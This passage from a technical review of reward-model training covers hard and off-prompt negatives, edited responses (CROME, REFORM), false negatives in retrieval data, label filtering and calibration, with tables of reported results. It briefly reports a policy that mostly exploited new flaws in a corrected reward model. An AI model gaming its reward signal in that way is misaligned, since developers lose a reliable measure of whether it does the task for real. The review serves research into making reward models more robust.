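### Prompts that change which response is best

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) kept the responses fixed and varied the prompts. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each making a different response the right one. For a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one.

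Ordinary preference data lack these conflicts. A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same response all four times and be right exactly once. Zhou and Li tested 24 models, including language models prompted to act as judges. They also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether each model ranked the four responses in the same order every time.

| Model | Right in pairs | Right out of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
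|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3), a reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, scoring one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The first two models scored highest of the 24, both on pairs and when choosing out of four. In the *Poolwise* audit, Skywork V2 (Qwen3) almost never preferred a random prompt to the right one. But when all four responses addressed the task and only one suited the user, it picked the right one about half the time. It has eight billion parameters and did as well as a language model with 235 billion, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

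The test covers style only, because Zhou and Li checked that the maths and coding answers were correct. Language models wrote all the responses and did most of the quality control, and people checked a fifth of the items. Some of the errors may therefore be cases where people would disagree too.

A developer could use the procedure behind the RMGAP benchmark to make training pairs. Each response would be the better one as often as the worse one, so no feature of the response alone would predict the label. Training on these pairs could also make a reward model less accurate, as Mao and colleagues' reversed pairs did. Prompts that vary in five ways might work better than Mao and colleagues' instructions about length alone, but this is untested.

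### Responses edited to be better or worse

An edited response can be closer still to the original, with the same topic, the same prompt and most of the same words. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed a method called CROME that combines edited responses with mismatched prompts:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for answering the prompt, such as accuracy.
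2. It rewrites the preferred response to make one quality worse, and the rejected response to make one quality better. The original beats the worsened version, and the improved version beats the original.
3. Two responses go under an unrelated prompt, and the pair counts as a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about stay in the training data.

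In the egg example, step 2 might add ten minutes in hot water to "About six minutes", or add a time to "That depends on taste". Step 3 might put both egg answers under the question about the Thirty Years' War. The rewritten version loses some comparisons and wins others, so the reward model can't succeed by recognising the language model's style alone.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma 2 9B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. For pointwise models, average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with CROME. For pairwise models, it was 81.2%, 82.5% and 87.8%. The results on RewardBench 2 show more clearly what each method taught:

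| Domain | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 58.6% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Factuality | 58.7% | 55.8% | 65.3% |
| Safety | 54.9% | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Maths | 63.9% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| Precise instructions | 33.8% | 37.5% | 31.9% |
| Ties (several right answers) | 77.9% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Overall | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |

RRM's off-prompt negatives raised accuracy by 16.6 points in the domain where wrong responses drift off topic, but lowered it by 2.9 points in factuality. CROME did almost as well in the off-topic domain and gained 6.5 points in factuality. This fits the theory that a reward model learns the differences its negatives contain. CROME did worse than ordinary training in maths and precise instructions, so its edits did not cover every difference that matters.

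Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise models without these ties, or with other kinds of tie, to find out how much the mismatched prompts contributed. The figures are differences from RRM in percentage points. The last column is for reWordBench, which alters RewardBench items in ways that keep the right answer the same, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

| Added to the original pairs | RewardBench | Chat Hard only | reWordBench |
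|---|---|---|---|
| Edited responses only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Edited responses, ties under unrelated prompts | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Edited responses, ties between paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Edited responses, ties between rewrites with the same content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Edited responses, ties under unrelated prompts and between same-content rewrites | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

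Most of the overall gain came from the edited responses, but with those alone, accuracy on Chat Hard was 7 points below RRM's. Adding ties under unrelated prompts recovered those points. These ties teach the model to score two responses equally when the prompt fits neither, which directly reduces the prompt-free gap that Mao and colleagues measured. Ties added little to RRM itself, perhaps because its training data already contained off-prompt negatives.

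Editing is affordable, since generating 600,000 responses cost about $120, less than half of the roughly $300 spent training the RRM model. Spending about the same extra amount to give RRM 50% more preference data left its accuracy unchanged at about 82.5%, while CROME reached 86.0% with a third less data than usual. Using a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, reduced CROME's accuracy from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above RRM's. With either editor, the trained reward model was more accurate on RewardBench than the editor was as a judge, so it was not just copying the editor's preferences.

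CROME also weakened the preference for length, at least on the benchmark. On RewardBench items where the right response is at least 100 tokens shorter, accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary training, 67.7% with RRM and 83.2% with CROME. When Srivastava and colleagues used these reward models to label pairs for DPO, the length-controlled win rates were 52.4%, 56.2% and 59.9% respectively. The policies' average response lengths differed little, at 3,572, 3,774 and 3,445. Responses were slightly longer with RRM than with ordinary training, whereas Liu and colleagues found that RRM made them much shorter. RRM's effect on length may therefore depend on the training data.

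### Simple edits compared with random mismatches

CROME's editor is a language model, but simple word substitutions can also work. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained reward models for image captions without human preferences. They used a caption from the Web as the better example and, as the worse one, either another image's caption or the same caption altered, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one.

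A model trained only on captions of other images reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a test of preferences than before training. Training on altered captions improved its performance on that test. With 15,000 pairs of each kind, altered captions also gave 3 to 4 points more accuracy than AI-labelled preference pairs. This comparison is limited because Li and colleagues trained only one layer of a few thousand parameters on top of a fixed model. When they trained the whole model, accuracy with the preference pairs rose by 11 points, which closed the gap.

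Altering captions takes very little compute. A single processor core made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. The two captions in each pair also share an author and style. When Li and colleagues instead used a language model's captions as the worse examples and human captions as the better ones, accuracy on the preference test fell to 36%, below chance, because the model had learned differences in authorship, length and style. A developer who uses one model to generate all the negatives but none of the positives takes the same risk.

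Two sets of edits can produce reward models that score alike on a benchmark but have learned different things. Li and colleagues split the altered captions by whether another vision model could detect the change, and trained one reward model on each half. The two models scored about the same on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging whether captions described things that weren't in the image.

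An AI agent's response is a sequence of actions, and a negative can contain a flaw anywhere in it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a benchmark with negatives from three sources: real mistakes by various models, rule-based changes such as a dropped constraint or a wrong budget, and small edits to the highest-scoring attempts. The small edits change what the agent tells the user but not its recorded actions, so the negative remains plausible.

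Edits can also make the better example harder. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tests this for a model that represents opinions as vectors. Its hard negatives keep an opinion's wording but reverse its stance, while its hard positives express the same stance in new words. On difficult test items, accuracy was 78.9% with hard negatives only, 74.1% with hard positives only and 79.9% with both. On ordinary test data, it was 66.8%, 66.0% and 68.5%. CROME's improved versions of rejected responses may help in a similar way, by showing the reward model that a response can keep most of a bad answer's wording and still be better.

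### Responses that the reward model misjudges

An editor has to decide which qualities to change, and may miss the ones that the reward model gets wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use the reward model to guide the search for its own errors. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on ordinary pairs and select the 5% with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential in training.
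2. For each selected prompt, write a good response with a low score. A policy trained on the preference data proposes the most likely next tokens, and the method repeatedly picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent.
3. Write a bad response with a high score in the same way, using a policy trained on reversed preferences and picking tokens that raise the reward.
4. Keep a new response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original one. Add these pairs with the correct labels and retrain.

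The selected pairs are the easiest in the dataset, whereas hard-negative mining usually selects hard ones. They are only the starting points for the search, which produces responses that the reward model ranks wrongly.

The search runs the reward model once for every candidate token. With ten candidates per step, a 200-token response takes 2,000 runs, although each can reuse the computation for the text so far. Limiting the search to 5% of the pairs keeps the total manageable.

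Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with Mistral 7B on two datasets about harmful content. They made the test responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases, or capitalised or misspelled harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than the original model's, though capitalisation was an exception. On unchanged test pairs, retraining lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset (three of 512 pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (nine of 512). Policies trained or selected with the retrained reward model were about as good as those that used the original, or slightly less harmful.

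REFORM assumes that a policy trained on the preferences writes good responses and that one trained on reversed preferences writes bad ones, so no person labels the new responses. This assumption is reasonable when the preferences are about harmfulness, but it would be weaker for factual questions, because a policy trained on reversed preferences may still give many correct answers.

Like ANCE in search, REFORM uses the current model to find that model's errors. But ANCE searches a fixed collection, whereas REFORM can find only text that one of its two policies is likely to write. REFORM also ran for only one round, while ANCE keeps mining new negatives during training. One round may not be enough, since the policy that Baldo and colleagues trained on a corrected reward model mostly exploited new flaws.

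### Errors from the current policy

The most direct source of relevant negatives is the policy that the developer wants to improve. Li and colleagues sampled 16 captions per image from their policy, used automatic checks to find the ones with errors, and retrained the reward model on the results. When this reward model picked the best of 16 captions, its choices scored 5.1 points lower than captions the policy produced without selection on a measure of how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image. A version for image generation raised the share of images that passed the checks by 5.4 points.

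The same retraining lowered the reward model's score on every benchmark used. A reward model that has specialised in one policy's errors may be worse at judging other models' responses, which is what the benchmarks measure. This is a reason to evaluate such a reward model on the policy's own outputs, and to expect that it will need retraining as the policy changes.

This method takes little work when responses can be checked automatically, as with objects in photographs, numerical answers and code. For most advice or essays, a person or a stronger model has to judge each new response. Li and colleagues also found that one round of DPO on the policy's own pairs reduced the same caption errors by 3 to 6 points. A developer who has labels for the policy's responses can therefore get a similar benefit without a separate reward model.

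### When a pair is too hard

A pair can be hard because people barely prefer one response to the other, or because the reward model misses a difference that people see easily. Pairs of the first kind give a noisier training signal. Suppose people prefer a response 55% of the time, and the reward model gives both responses the same score. Then 45 of every 100 labels push the scores in the wrong direction, and it takes about 100 such pairs for the average push to be as large as its random error. If people prefer the response 90% of the time, a single pair is enough. A reward model may have trouble ranking "six minutes" and "eleven minutes" as times for boiling an egg, but nearly everyone who wants a soft yolk would agree on the label.

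In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study of difficulty in preference data, using DPO. They trained six models on random halves of a dataset and measured each pair's difficulty as its average loss under the models that had not seen it. Different models learned the test pairs in much the same order, so difficulty was not just an accident of one run.

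Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, gave much better policies than training on all of it. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Measure | All pairs | Easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Raw | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Raw | 15.5% | 25.3% |

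The easy pairs were presented in order of difficulty, but shuffling them made little difference, so the gain came from leaving out the hard ones. Larger models could use more of the data. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to train on was 64% for a model with three billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs are too difficult for a model to learn.

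They also tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40%. This did not help, so most of those labels were probably not backwards. But many could still have been close to random. If people were evenly divided about a pair, its label would be random whether or not it was reversed.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a similar pattern for preference training without a separate reward model. It split the dataset into three parts by the gap between the two responses' ratings, and the pairs with large gaps gave the best policies. The paper still argues against the common practice of discarding the close pairs, and instead trains on the easier pairs first. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) uses an automatic verifier to select hard negatives, which are maths solutions that are almost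 correct but contain a fatal error. Because the verifier selects them, the label can be reliable even though the two solutions look alike.

These results may not carry over to reward models, and Gao and colleagues say they tested their principle only for DPO. DPO has to change how likely the policy is to write each response. When two responses share most of their wording, lowering the probability of one can easily lower the other's too. A reward model only has to give the two responses different scores.

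The evidence on reward models is less direct, and some of it suggests the opposite. RRM and CROME both keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and both improved accuracy. Most of those pairs are labelled by how they were made, such as which response belongs to the prompt or which version contains the added flaw, rather than by a close human judgement. Li and colleagues found that presenting negatives from easy to hard, or from hard to easy, changed their caption models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

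Some developers save the hardest pairs for the end of training and mix them with easier ones. *E-GenRM* (2026) does this for a shopping-assistant reward model that writes out its judgements, using pairs in which both products meet the user's stated requirements. It selects pairs with similar overall ratings and pairs for which about half of the judgements by larger models disagree with the label. By the reasoning above, some of these labels will carry little information, so mixing in standard examples is a sensible precaution.

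The best proportion of hard negatives probably depends on how reliably a developer can identify them. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) varies the proportion for a judge model that ranks lists containing eight negatives. Raising the number of hard negatives from two to four produced most of the gain on every task. Raising it to six improved no results and made most slightly worse, which the paper attributes to errors in the similarity scores used to choose the hard negatives.

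## How often is a negative really an acceptable answer?

Some hard negatives are acceptable answers that the training data label as worse. In one check of search results, about 70% of the unlabelled passages near the top were relevant. Random responses written for other prompts are probably acceptable far less often, but the exceptions include refusals and other stock replies. A filter that favours difficult pairs can give these mislabelled pairs a larger share of the training data.

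### Unlabelled passages that answer the query

MS MARCO averages only 1.1 labelled passages per query. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, read top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 queries and found that about 70% were relevant. For a query about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked passage explains that kilo means a thousand and mega a million. That passage has no label, so a developer mining hard negatives would train the model to reject it.

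These errors did a lot of damage. The table shows mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO.

| Training negatives | MRR, top 10 |
|---|---|
| Other passages in the batch | 0.324 |
| Other passages in the batches on all GPUs | 0.333 |
| Hard negatives added, unfiltered | 0.260 |
| Hard negatives added, filtered | 0.364 |

The filter is a cross-encoder that estimates how likely each passage is to be relevant. Qu and colleagues kept a mined passage as a negative only if it scored below 0.1. They trained the cross-encoder on the same incomplete labels, but drew its negatives at random from the top 1,000, where fewer passages are relevant. When they checked a sample of its confident judgements, more than 90% were right.

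Xiong and colleagues had improved their retriever, ANCE, with unfiltered negatives drawn at random from the top 200 results. The ANCE and RocketQA studies differ in too many ways for us to be certain why their results contrast, but sampling depth may be part of the reason, since the RocketQA filter rejected more passages near the top of the list.

### Thresholds that depend on the positive

A good match may score 0.9 for one query and 0.6 for another, so a single fixed cut-off doesn't suit every query. *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets the limit relative to the labelled passage's score. If that passage scores 0.80 and the threshold is 95%, the method discards any candidate above 0.76 as a probable false negative and uses the highest-scoring remaining candidates as negatives.

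The comparison with simpler filters used a seven-billion-parameter embedding model to find and score the candidates. The figures are nDCG scores, which measure ranking quality, give the most credit for relevant passages near the top, and have a maximum of 1.

| Filter on mined negatives | E5 large, 3 tests | Mistral 7B, 3 tests | Mistral 7B, 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 0.621 | 0.514 |
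| Skip the top 10 candidates | 0.570 | 0.634 | 0.547 |
| Drop candidates above 0.7 | 0.576 | 0.618 | 0.558 |
| Drop candidates less than 0.05 below the positive | 0.584 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Drop candidates above 95% of the positive's score | 0.586 | 0.648 | 0.606 |

The researchers chose the thresholds using the first column, so the 15 tests are better evidence. The E5 model scored 0.525 with random negatives. Mining without a filter therefore helped only slightly, and about three quarters of the benefit of hard negatives came from removing the doubtful ones.

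Moreira and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 70B to rate a sample of the negatives. Without a filter, it rated 38.8% of them relevant for Natural Questions and 47% for Stack Exchange. The relative thresholds reduced these rates by 57% and 50%, so roughly one in six negatives for Natural Questions and one in four for Stack Exchange were still false negatives. The 95% rule remains in use, for example in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes NVIDIA models for searching images of document pages.

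A developer can't directly apply the 95% rule to a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, because a percentage depends on where zero is, and this loss leaves zero arbitrary. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the negative scores 0.4, the limit is 1.14 and the rule keeps the negative. If a prompt offset of 100 raises the scores to 101.2 and 100.4, the limit becomes 96.1 and the rule discards the same negative. A fixed margin below the preferred response's score avoids this problem, because the offset cancels.

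### Relabelling passages with a language model

Score thresholds only guess which passages are relevant. In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models read the passages to judge their relevance. The researchers first found that dropping eight of the 15 datasets in a widely used retrieval collection, and with them more than half of the 1.6 million training pairs, raised a small retriever's average nDCG from 0.519 to 0.529. This suggests that some of the data were harmful, but it doesn't show that false negatives were the reason. A dataset can also hurt because its questions are unlike those in the tests, and the researchers chose the seven remaining datasets partly by their effect on the test results.

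They then looked for false negatives in those seven datasets. GPT-4o mini checked up to 25 negatives per query, and GPT-4o rechecked the flagged queries. The first pass cost about $300 and the second about $3,000. They left out one dataset, ArguAna, because its task is to find counterarguments.

| Dataset | Queries | Share with at least one false negative |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 67% |
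| FiQA | 5,500 | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR | 12,655 | 3% |

These percentages are shares of queries, not of negatives. They come from the paper's counts, though its text gives 56% for MS MARCO. In 58% of the affected queries, only one negative was false.

Thakur and colleagues tried discarding the whole query, removing only the false negatives, and relabelling them as positives. They compared these with the 95% threshold and with distillation, in which the retriever learns to imitate a cross-encoder's scores instead of the labels. The table gives nDCG for E5 base, a retriever with 110 million parameters.

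| Treatment | 16 tests | The 7 least like the training data | 5 specialised domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| Discard the query | 0.506 | 0.423 | 0.364 |
| Remove the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.374 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.386 |
| 95% threshold | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.376 |
| Distillation | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.401 |

Relabelling worked better than removal, and distillation was the strongest alternative. The gains were much smaller than in *RocketQA*, perhaps because each query in this collection still had many correct negatives.

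Relabelling also improved a cross-encoder reranker, from 0.575 to 0.583. Thakur and colleagues suggest that cross-encoders may be less sensitive to false negatives than retrievers, but the evidence is weak, because the reranker's gain of 0.008 lies between those of their two retrievers (0.007 and 0.014). Reward models are built like cross-encoders, so they may not be immune to false negatives either.

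The language models' judgements were far from perfect. On 670 pairs of queries and negatives, GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For example, when a query asked which of two named magazines is about food, GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, made the judgement more specific. Their language model, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks these extracts together with the one from the labelled passage. Three rules follow:

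- A negative whose extract ranks above that of the labelled passage becomes a positive.
- A negative whose extract ranks below it leaves the training data, since it may be partly right.
- A negative with no answer stays a negative.

On average, the model relabelled 1.6 of the ten negatives per query and removed 2.2. With both steps, E5 base reached 0.521 on the 16 tests. The paper reports 0.511 for relabelling alone, but the individual test scores behind that figure all match those that Thakur and colleagues published for removing negatives flagged by GPT-4o mini, which suggests a copying error. The results for a second, larger retriever are more reliable. It scored 0.546 with the original data, 0.547 with removal, 0.551 with relabelling and 0.554 with both.

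Correcting negatives with a weak judge can be worse than not correcting them. When Choi and colleagues used the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the judge, it relabelled or removed seven in ten negatives, and E5 base scored 0.501, lower than with no correction.

### Correcting for an assumed error rate

With in-batch negatives, a larger batch makes each query more likely to have at least one false negative. If each negative is false with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n negatives is false is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

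| Negatives per prompt | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 7% | 30% |
| 31 | 3% | 27% | 80% |
| 127 | 12% | 72% | 99.9% |

The share of false negatives stays at q whatever the batch size, but even a small share can have a large influence. Suppose a reward model scores 126 negatives 5 points below the preferred response and one false negative the same as the preferred response. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.007 for each of the 126 pairs and 0.5 for the false negative, so the false negative contributes over a third of the summed slope.

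Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct the loss without identifying any false negatives. They treat the pool from which they sample as a mixture, in which a share τ of the examples are really positives. The average of any quantity over the true negatives is then

(average over the pool − τ · average over positives) / (1 − τ)

They apply this to the exponentiated scores in the contrastive loss. With a positive scoring s₀ and N sampled negatives scoring s₁ to s_N, the corrected loss is

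loss = −log [ exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + N·G) ]

where G = [average of exp(sᵢ) − τ · exp(s₀)] / (1 − τ)

For example, if a positive scores 1.2 and its ten negatives are nine true negatives at −1 and one false negative at 1.2, the ordinary loss is 1.10. With τ = 0.1, the correction subtracts the contribution of one expected false negative and scales up the rest. This gives 0.75, the same loss as ten true negatives at −1. The match is exact only because the sample contains the expected number of false negatives. When a sample contains fewer, the correction can subtract too much, so the method keeps G from falling below the smallest value that the scores allow. Reward-model scores have no fixed minimum, so a developer would have to choose one.

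The correction raised accuracy by up to 4.3 points on STL10, an image dataset. It helped less with text, improving four of six sentence-classification tasks by at most 1.6 points and making the other two slightly worse.

Chuang and colleagues use one value of τ for every example. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) lets τ vary between examples. A reward model would need this too, because a stock refusal is acceptable for many dangerous requests but for almost no harmless ones. A constant τ also addresses only the less serious case, in which false negatives are a random sample of the positives and leave the ideal ranking unchanged. It doesn't correct for false negatives that are mostly of one type.

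### Off-prompt responses that fit the prompt anyway

A response to a random prompt is usually a safe negative, but there are at least four kinds of exception.

- Refusals: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" may come from a request for a phishing email. It is just as suitable when a user asks how to open a neighbour's safe.
- Clarifying questions: "Could you paste the text you'd like me to look at?" is the right reply to anyone who asks for corrections and forgets the attachment.
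- Short answers: "Green" may answer a question about mixing blue and yellow paint, and it is also a correct reply to "Name a color of the rainbow".
- Near-duplicate prompts: an answer about eggs for ramen also suits somebody who wants a soft yolk.

A negative is more likely to be an acceptable answer when the prompt is short or vague. *WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026) contains 198 million question–answer pairs collected from websites' FAQs. One question, from a foot clinic, is "Will it be painful?" Without the name of the page, a reassuring answer from a dentist's site would fit equally well. Follow-up messages in a chat have the same problem if a developer separates them from the earlier conversation.

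Exact duplicates of a prompt are rare in random draws but common in carelessly built batches. A prompt with nine ranked responses produces 36 pairs. In a shuffled dataset of 700,000 pairs, a random draw hits another pair for the same prompt about once in 20,000 draws. If the pairs are in their original order, a batch of 32 may come entirely from one prompt, in which case all the responses meant to be off-prompt will be responses to that same prompt.

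A single refusal taken from another prompt can produce several wrong labels. Suppose the prompt is dangerous, the chosen response refuses, the rejected one complies, and one of the four responses that RRM adds from other prompts is also a refusal. That added refusal appears in five of the 14 new examples. RRM labels it worse than the chosen response, though the two are equally good, and worse than the harmful one, though it is better. In the other three examples, RRM labels it as tied with irrelevant text.

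### When the on-prompt response should lose

The rule that on-topic responses always win can fail even if the off-prompt response is irrelevant. Suppose the rejected response to the question about the safe gives working instructions. The rule ranks it above the sentence about the Peace of Westphalia, which is useless but harmless. A labeller who judged only helpfulness might agree with that ranking, so the label depends on what the developer wants the reward to measure.

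Liu and colleagues assume that rejected responses are acceptable answers. This is reasonable for most of their data, but 26,874 of their original pairs (about 4%) come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. When the rejected response is harmful, it is still labelled the winner in four of the eight new examples that have a winner. The safety screening that Liu and colleagues suggest would catch the clear cases.

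Confident errors are harder to classify. "About eleven minutes" is a poor answer for someone who wants a soft yolk, and it may mislead them, whereas an account of a peace treaty would not. Most people would probably still call the egg answer the better attempt, but they might not say the same of an answer that gave the wrong dose of a medicine.

### What RRM's filter keeps

RRM uses an ordinary reward model to estimate the probability that the first response beats the second, and keeps a new example only if that estimate is at least 0.2 away from the assigned label. The invented cases below show why this selects both useful and mislabelled examples.

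| Prompt and responses | Assigned label | Ordinary model | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs: good answer against one line on Westphalia | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Dropped, label right |
| Eggs: short good answer against a long essay on Westphalia | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Kept, label right |
| Safe: harmful instructions against an off-prompt refusal | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Kept, label wrong |
| Safe: off-prompt refusal against one line on Westphalia | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Kept, label wrong |

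The method needs examples like the second row, which corrects a preference for length. But if the ordinary model is any good, it will also disagree with most of the wrong labels, so the filter will keep them.

According to the published totals, about 35% of the sampled examples passed the filter. The share of mislabelled examples could therefore rise by a factor of at most 2.9, which would happen if every one of them passed. An initial error rate of 2% would then become 5.8% of the surviving examples, and 4.1% of the whole training set once the original pairs are included.

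*RocketQA* does almost the opposite, keeping only the negatives that its cross-encoder confidently rejects. These negatives are still difficult because a different, less accurate model, the retriever, selected them because they looked relevant. In RRM, a single reward model decides which examples are difficult, and nothing checks their labels. The original preference data had been filtered more cautiously, with similarly rated pairs deleted as likely to be mislabelled.

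An upper limit on the difference, such as 0.8, would remove the third row of the table, but it would also remove the most valuable pairs, those in which length badly misleads the ordinary model. The difference alone can't separate the two cases. RRM's effect on safety scores varied across different groups' experiments, but those experiments also differed in their data and in the quality of the ordinary model, so they don't settle how much harm the wrong labels do.

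### Estimating the rate for off-prompt responses

The rates from search come from passages that a retriever chose for their similarity to the query, so they are a better guide to near-prompt negatives than to random ones. The rate for random negatives can be roughly estimated. If 5% of the prompts in a dataset call for a refusal and 5% of the responses are refusals, random pairing matches a refusal with a prompt that calls for one only 0.25% of the time. Among the prompts that call for a refusal, however, one negative in 20 is an acceptable answer. With four random negatives per prompt, about 19% of those prompts receive at least one such negative.

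In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's audit, the most prompt-sensitive reward models scored about 1% of responses at least as high under one of four random prompts as under the response's own prompt, or roughly 0.25% per random prompt. This is weak evidence of how often a random negative is acceptable, because reward models make mistakes and the audit varied the prompt rather than the response.

A developer can measure the rate directly by having people judge a sample of negatives. If they judge five of 500 acceptable, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The developer should draw the sample after any filtering, which can change the rate. The developer should also take a separate sample of prompts that call for refusals, since a sample of 500 from the whole dataset would include only about 25 of them.

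### Comparing the remedies

Excluding negatives from similar prompts is the easiest remedy, but it addresses only near-duplicates. A refusal written for a prompt about phishing may also suit a question about a safe, even though the subjects are unrelated. To catch stock replies like this, a developer could instead exclude very short responses and those that occur under many prompts. Even for near-duplicates, the right similarity threshold is uncertain. Dinzinger and colleagues used a threshold to remove repeated questions from the first version of their dataset, but dropped it from the second because they found it difficult to set.

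Filtering with a separate language model as judge can catch all four kinds of exception. The judge needs to decide only whether the off-prompt response is an acceptable answer, and the developer drops the pair if it is. The main risk is a weak judge, as the results with the smaller Qwen3 model show. Specialised rerankers are not a reliable substitute. On FiQA and HotpotQA, the best of the six that Thakur and colleagues tested found only 53% and 64% of the false negatives that GPT-4o had identified.

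Relabelling gave better results than removal in search, but it is harder for the judge in reward modelling. A search developer can add a second relevant passage without deciding whether it is better than the first, but a preference pair needs a winner, and people often disagree about which of two acceptable responses is better. Relabelling is easier when only the off-prompt response is acceptable, for example when it is a refusal and the on-prompt response gives harmful instructions. Reversing the label then teaches the reward model to prefer the refusal, which is more useful than deleting the pair.

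A tie is the right label for two responses that are about equally good, such as two refusals of the same request. It trains the model to give them the same score, so a stock reply doesn't get a lower score for being common. A tie is wrong if only one of the responses is acceptable, which can happen with RRM's automatic ties between off-prompt responses.

Soft labels replace certainty with a probability. If a developer thinks that a share q of the off-prompt responses are as good as the on-prompt ones or better, the target becomes 1 − q:

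loss = −(1 − q) · log σ(Δ) − q · log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the on-prompt score minus the off-prompt score. With q = 0.02, the loss is lowest at Δ = log 49 ≈ 3.9, so training stops pushing easy pairs apart beyond that point. But using the same q for every pair does little to protect false negatives. When the two scores are equal, the slope is 0.48 instead of 0.5, so training pushes the acceptable response down only slightly less than with q = 0.

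Soft labels are more useful when a judge sets them separately for each pair, for instance 0.98 for a sentence about Westphalia and 0.5 for a second refusal. Distillation in search works on the same principle and did about as well as relabelling. But when Dinzinger and colleagues trained retrievers in many languages on a cross-encoder's scores, results in languages other than English improved more consistently than with ordinary labels, while results in English often got worse. A reward model trained this way would also inherit its judge's mistakes, including any preference for length that the off-prompt responses were meant to correct.

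## Do the scores become better calibrated?

Using off-prompt responses as negatives probably does little to improve the calibration of a reward model's scores, and it may make the model's predictions less accurate for common replies such as refusals. It also leaves the prompt offset undetermined, so scores for different prompts remain hard to compare. Most of the direct measurements come from search and recommendation. The most informative experiments on reward models changed the training ratings rather than the negatives.

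### Three things that calibration can mean

People call a reward model's scores calibrated for three different reasons, and a model can have any one of these properties without the others.

- Its probabilities match what happens. When the model gives responses an 80% chance of winning, about 80% of them should win. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups similar predictions and averages the difference between the predicted and observed rates. Suppose 100 predictions of 60% come true 58 times and 100 predictions of 90% come true 75 times. The differences are 0.02 and 0.15, so the error is 0.085.
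- Its scores are comparable across prompts. One measure is the average human rating of the responses that a developer keeps when taking the highest scores from many prompts. Suppose two answers about eggs have ratings of 4 and 3 and scores of 1.2 and 0.4, while two answers about the Thirty Years' War have ratings of 2 and 1 and scores of 5.2 and 4.1. The order is right within each prompt, but the two highest scores give an average rating of 1.5 instead of 3.5.
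- Its highest-scored response is the best one. The measure is the average quality of the top-scored response to each prompt. Suppose a model ranks 99 of 100 responses correctly and puts the worst one first. It gets 98% of the pairs right, yet best-of-100 selection returns the worst response.

Simple changes to the scores show how separate these properties are.

| Change | Predicted preferences | Selection across prompts | Best of N |
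|---|---|---|---|
| Double every score | Change | Same | Same |
| Add a different amount for each prompt | Same | Changes | Same |
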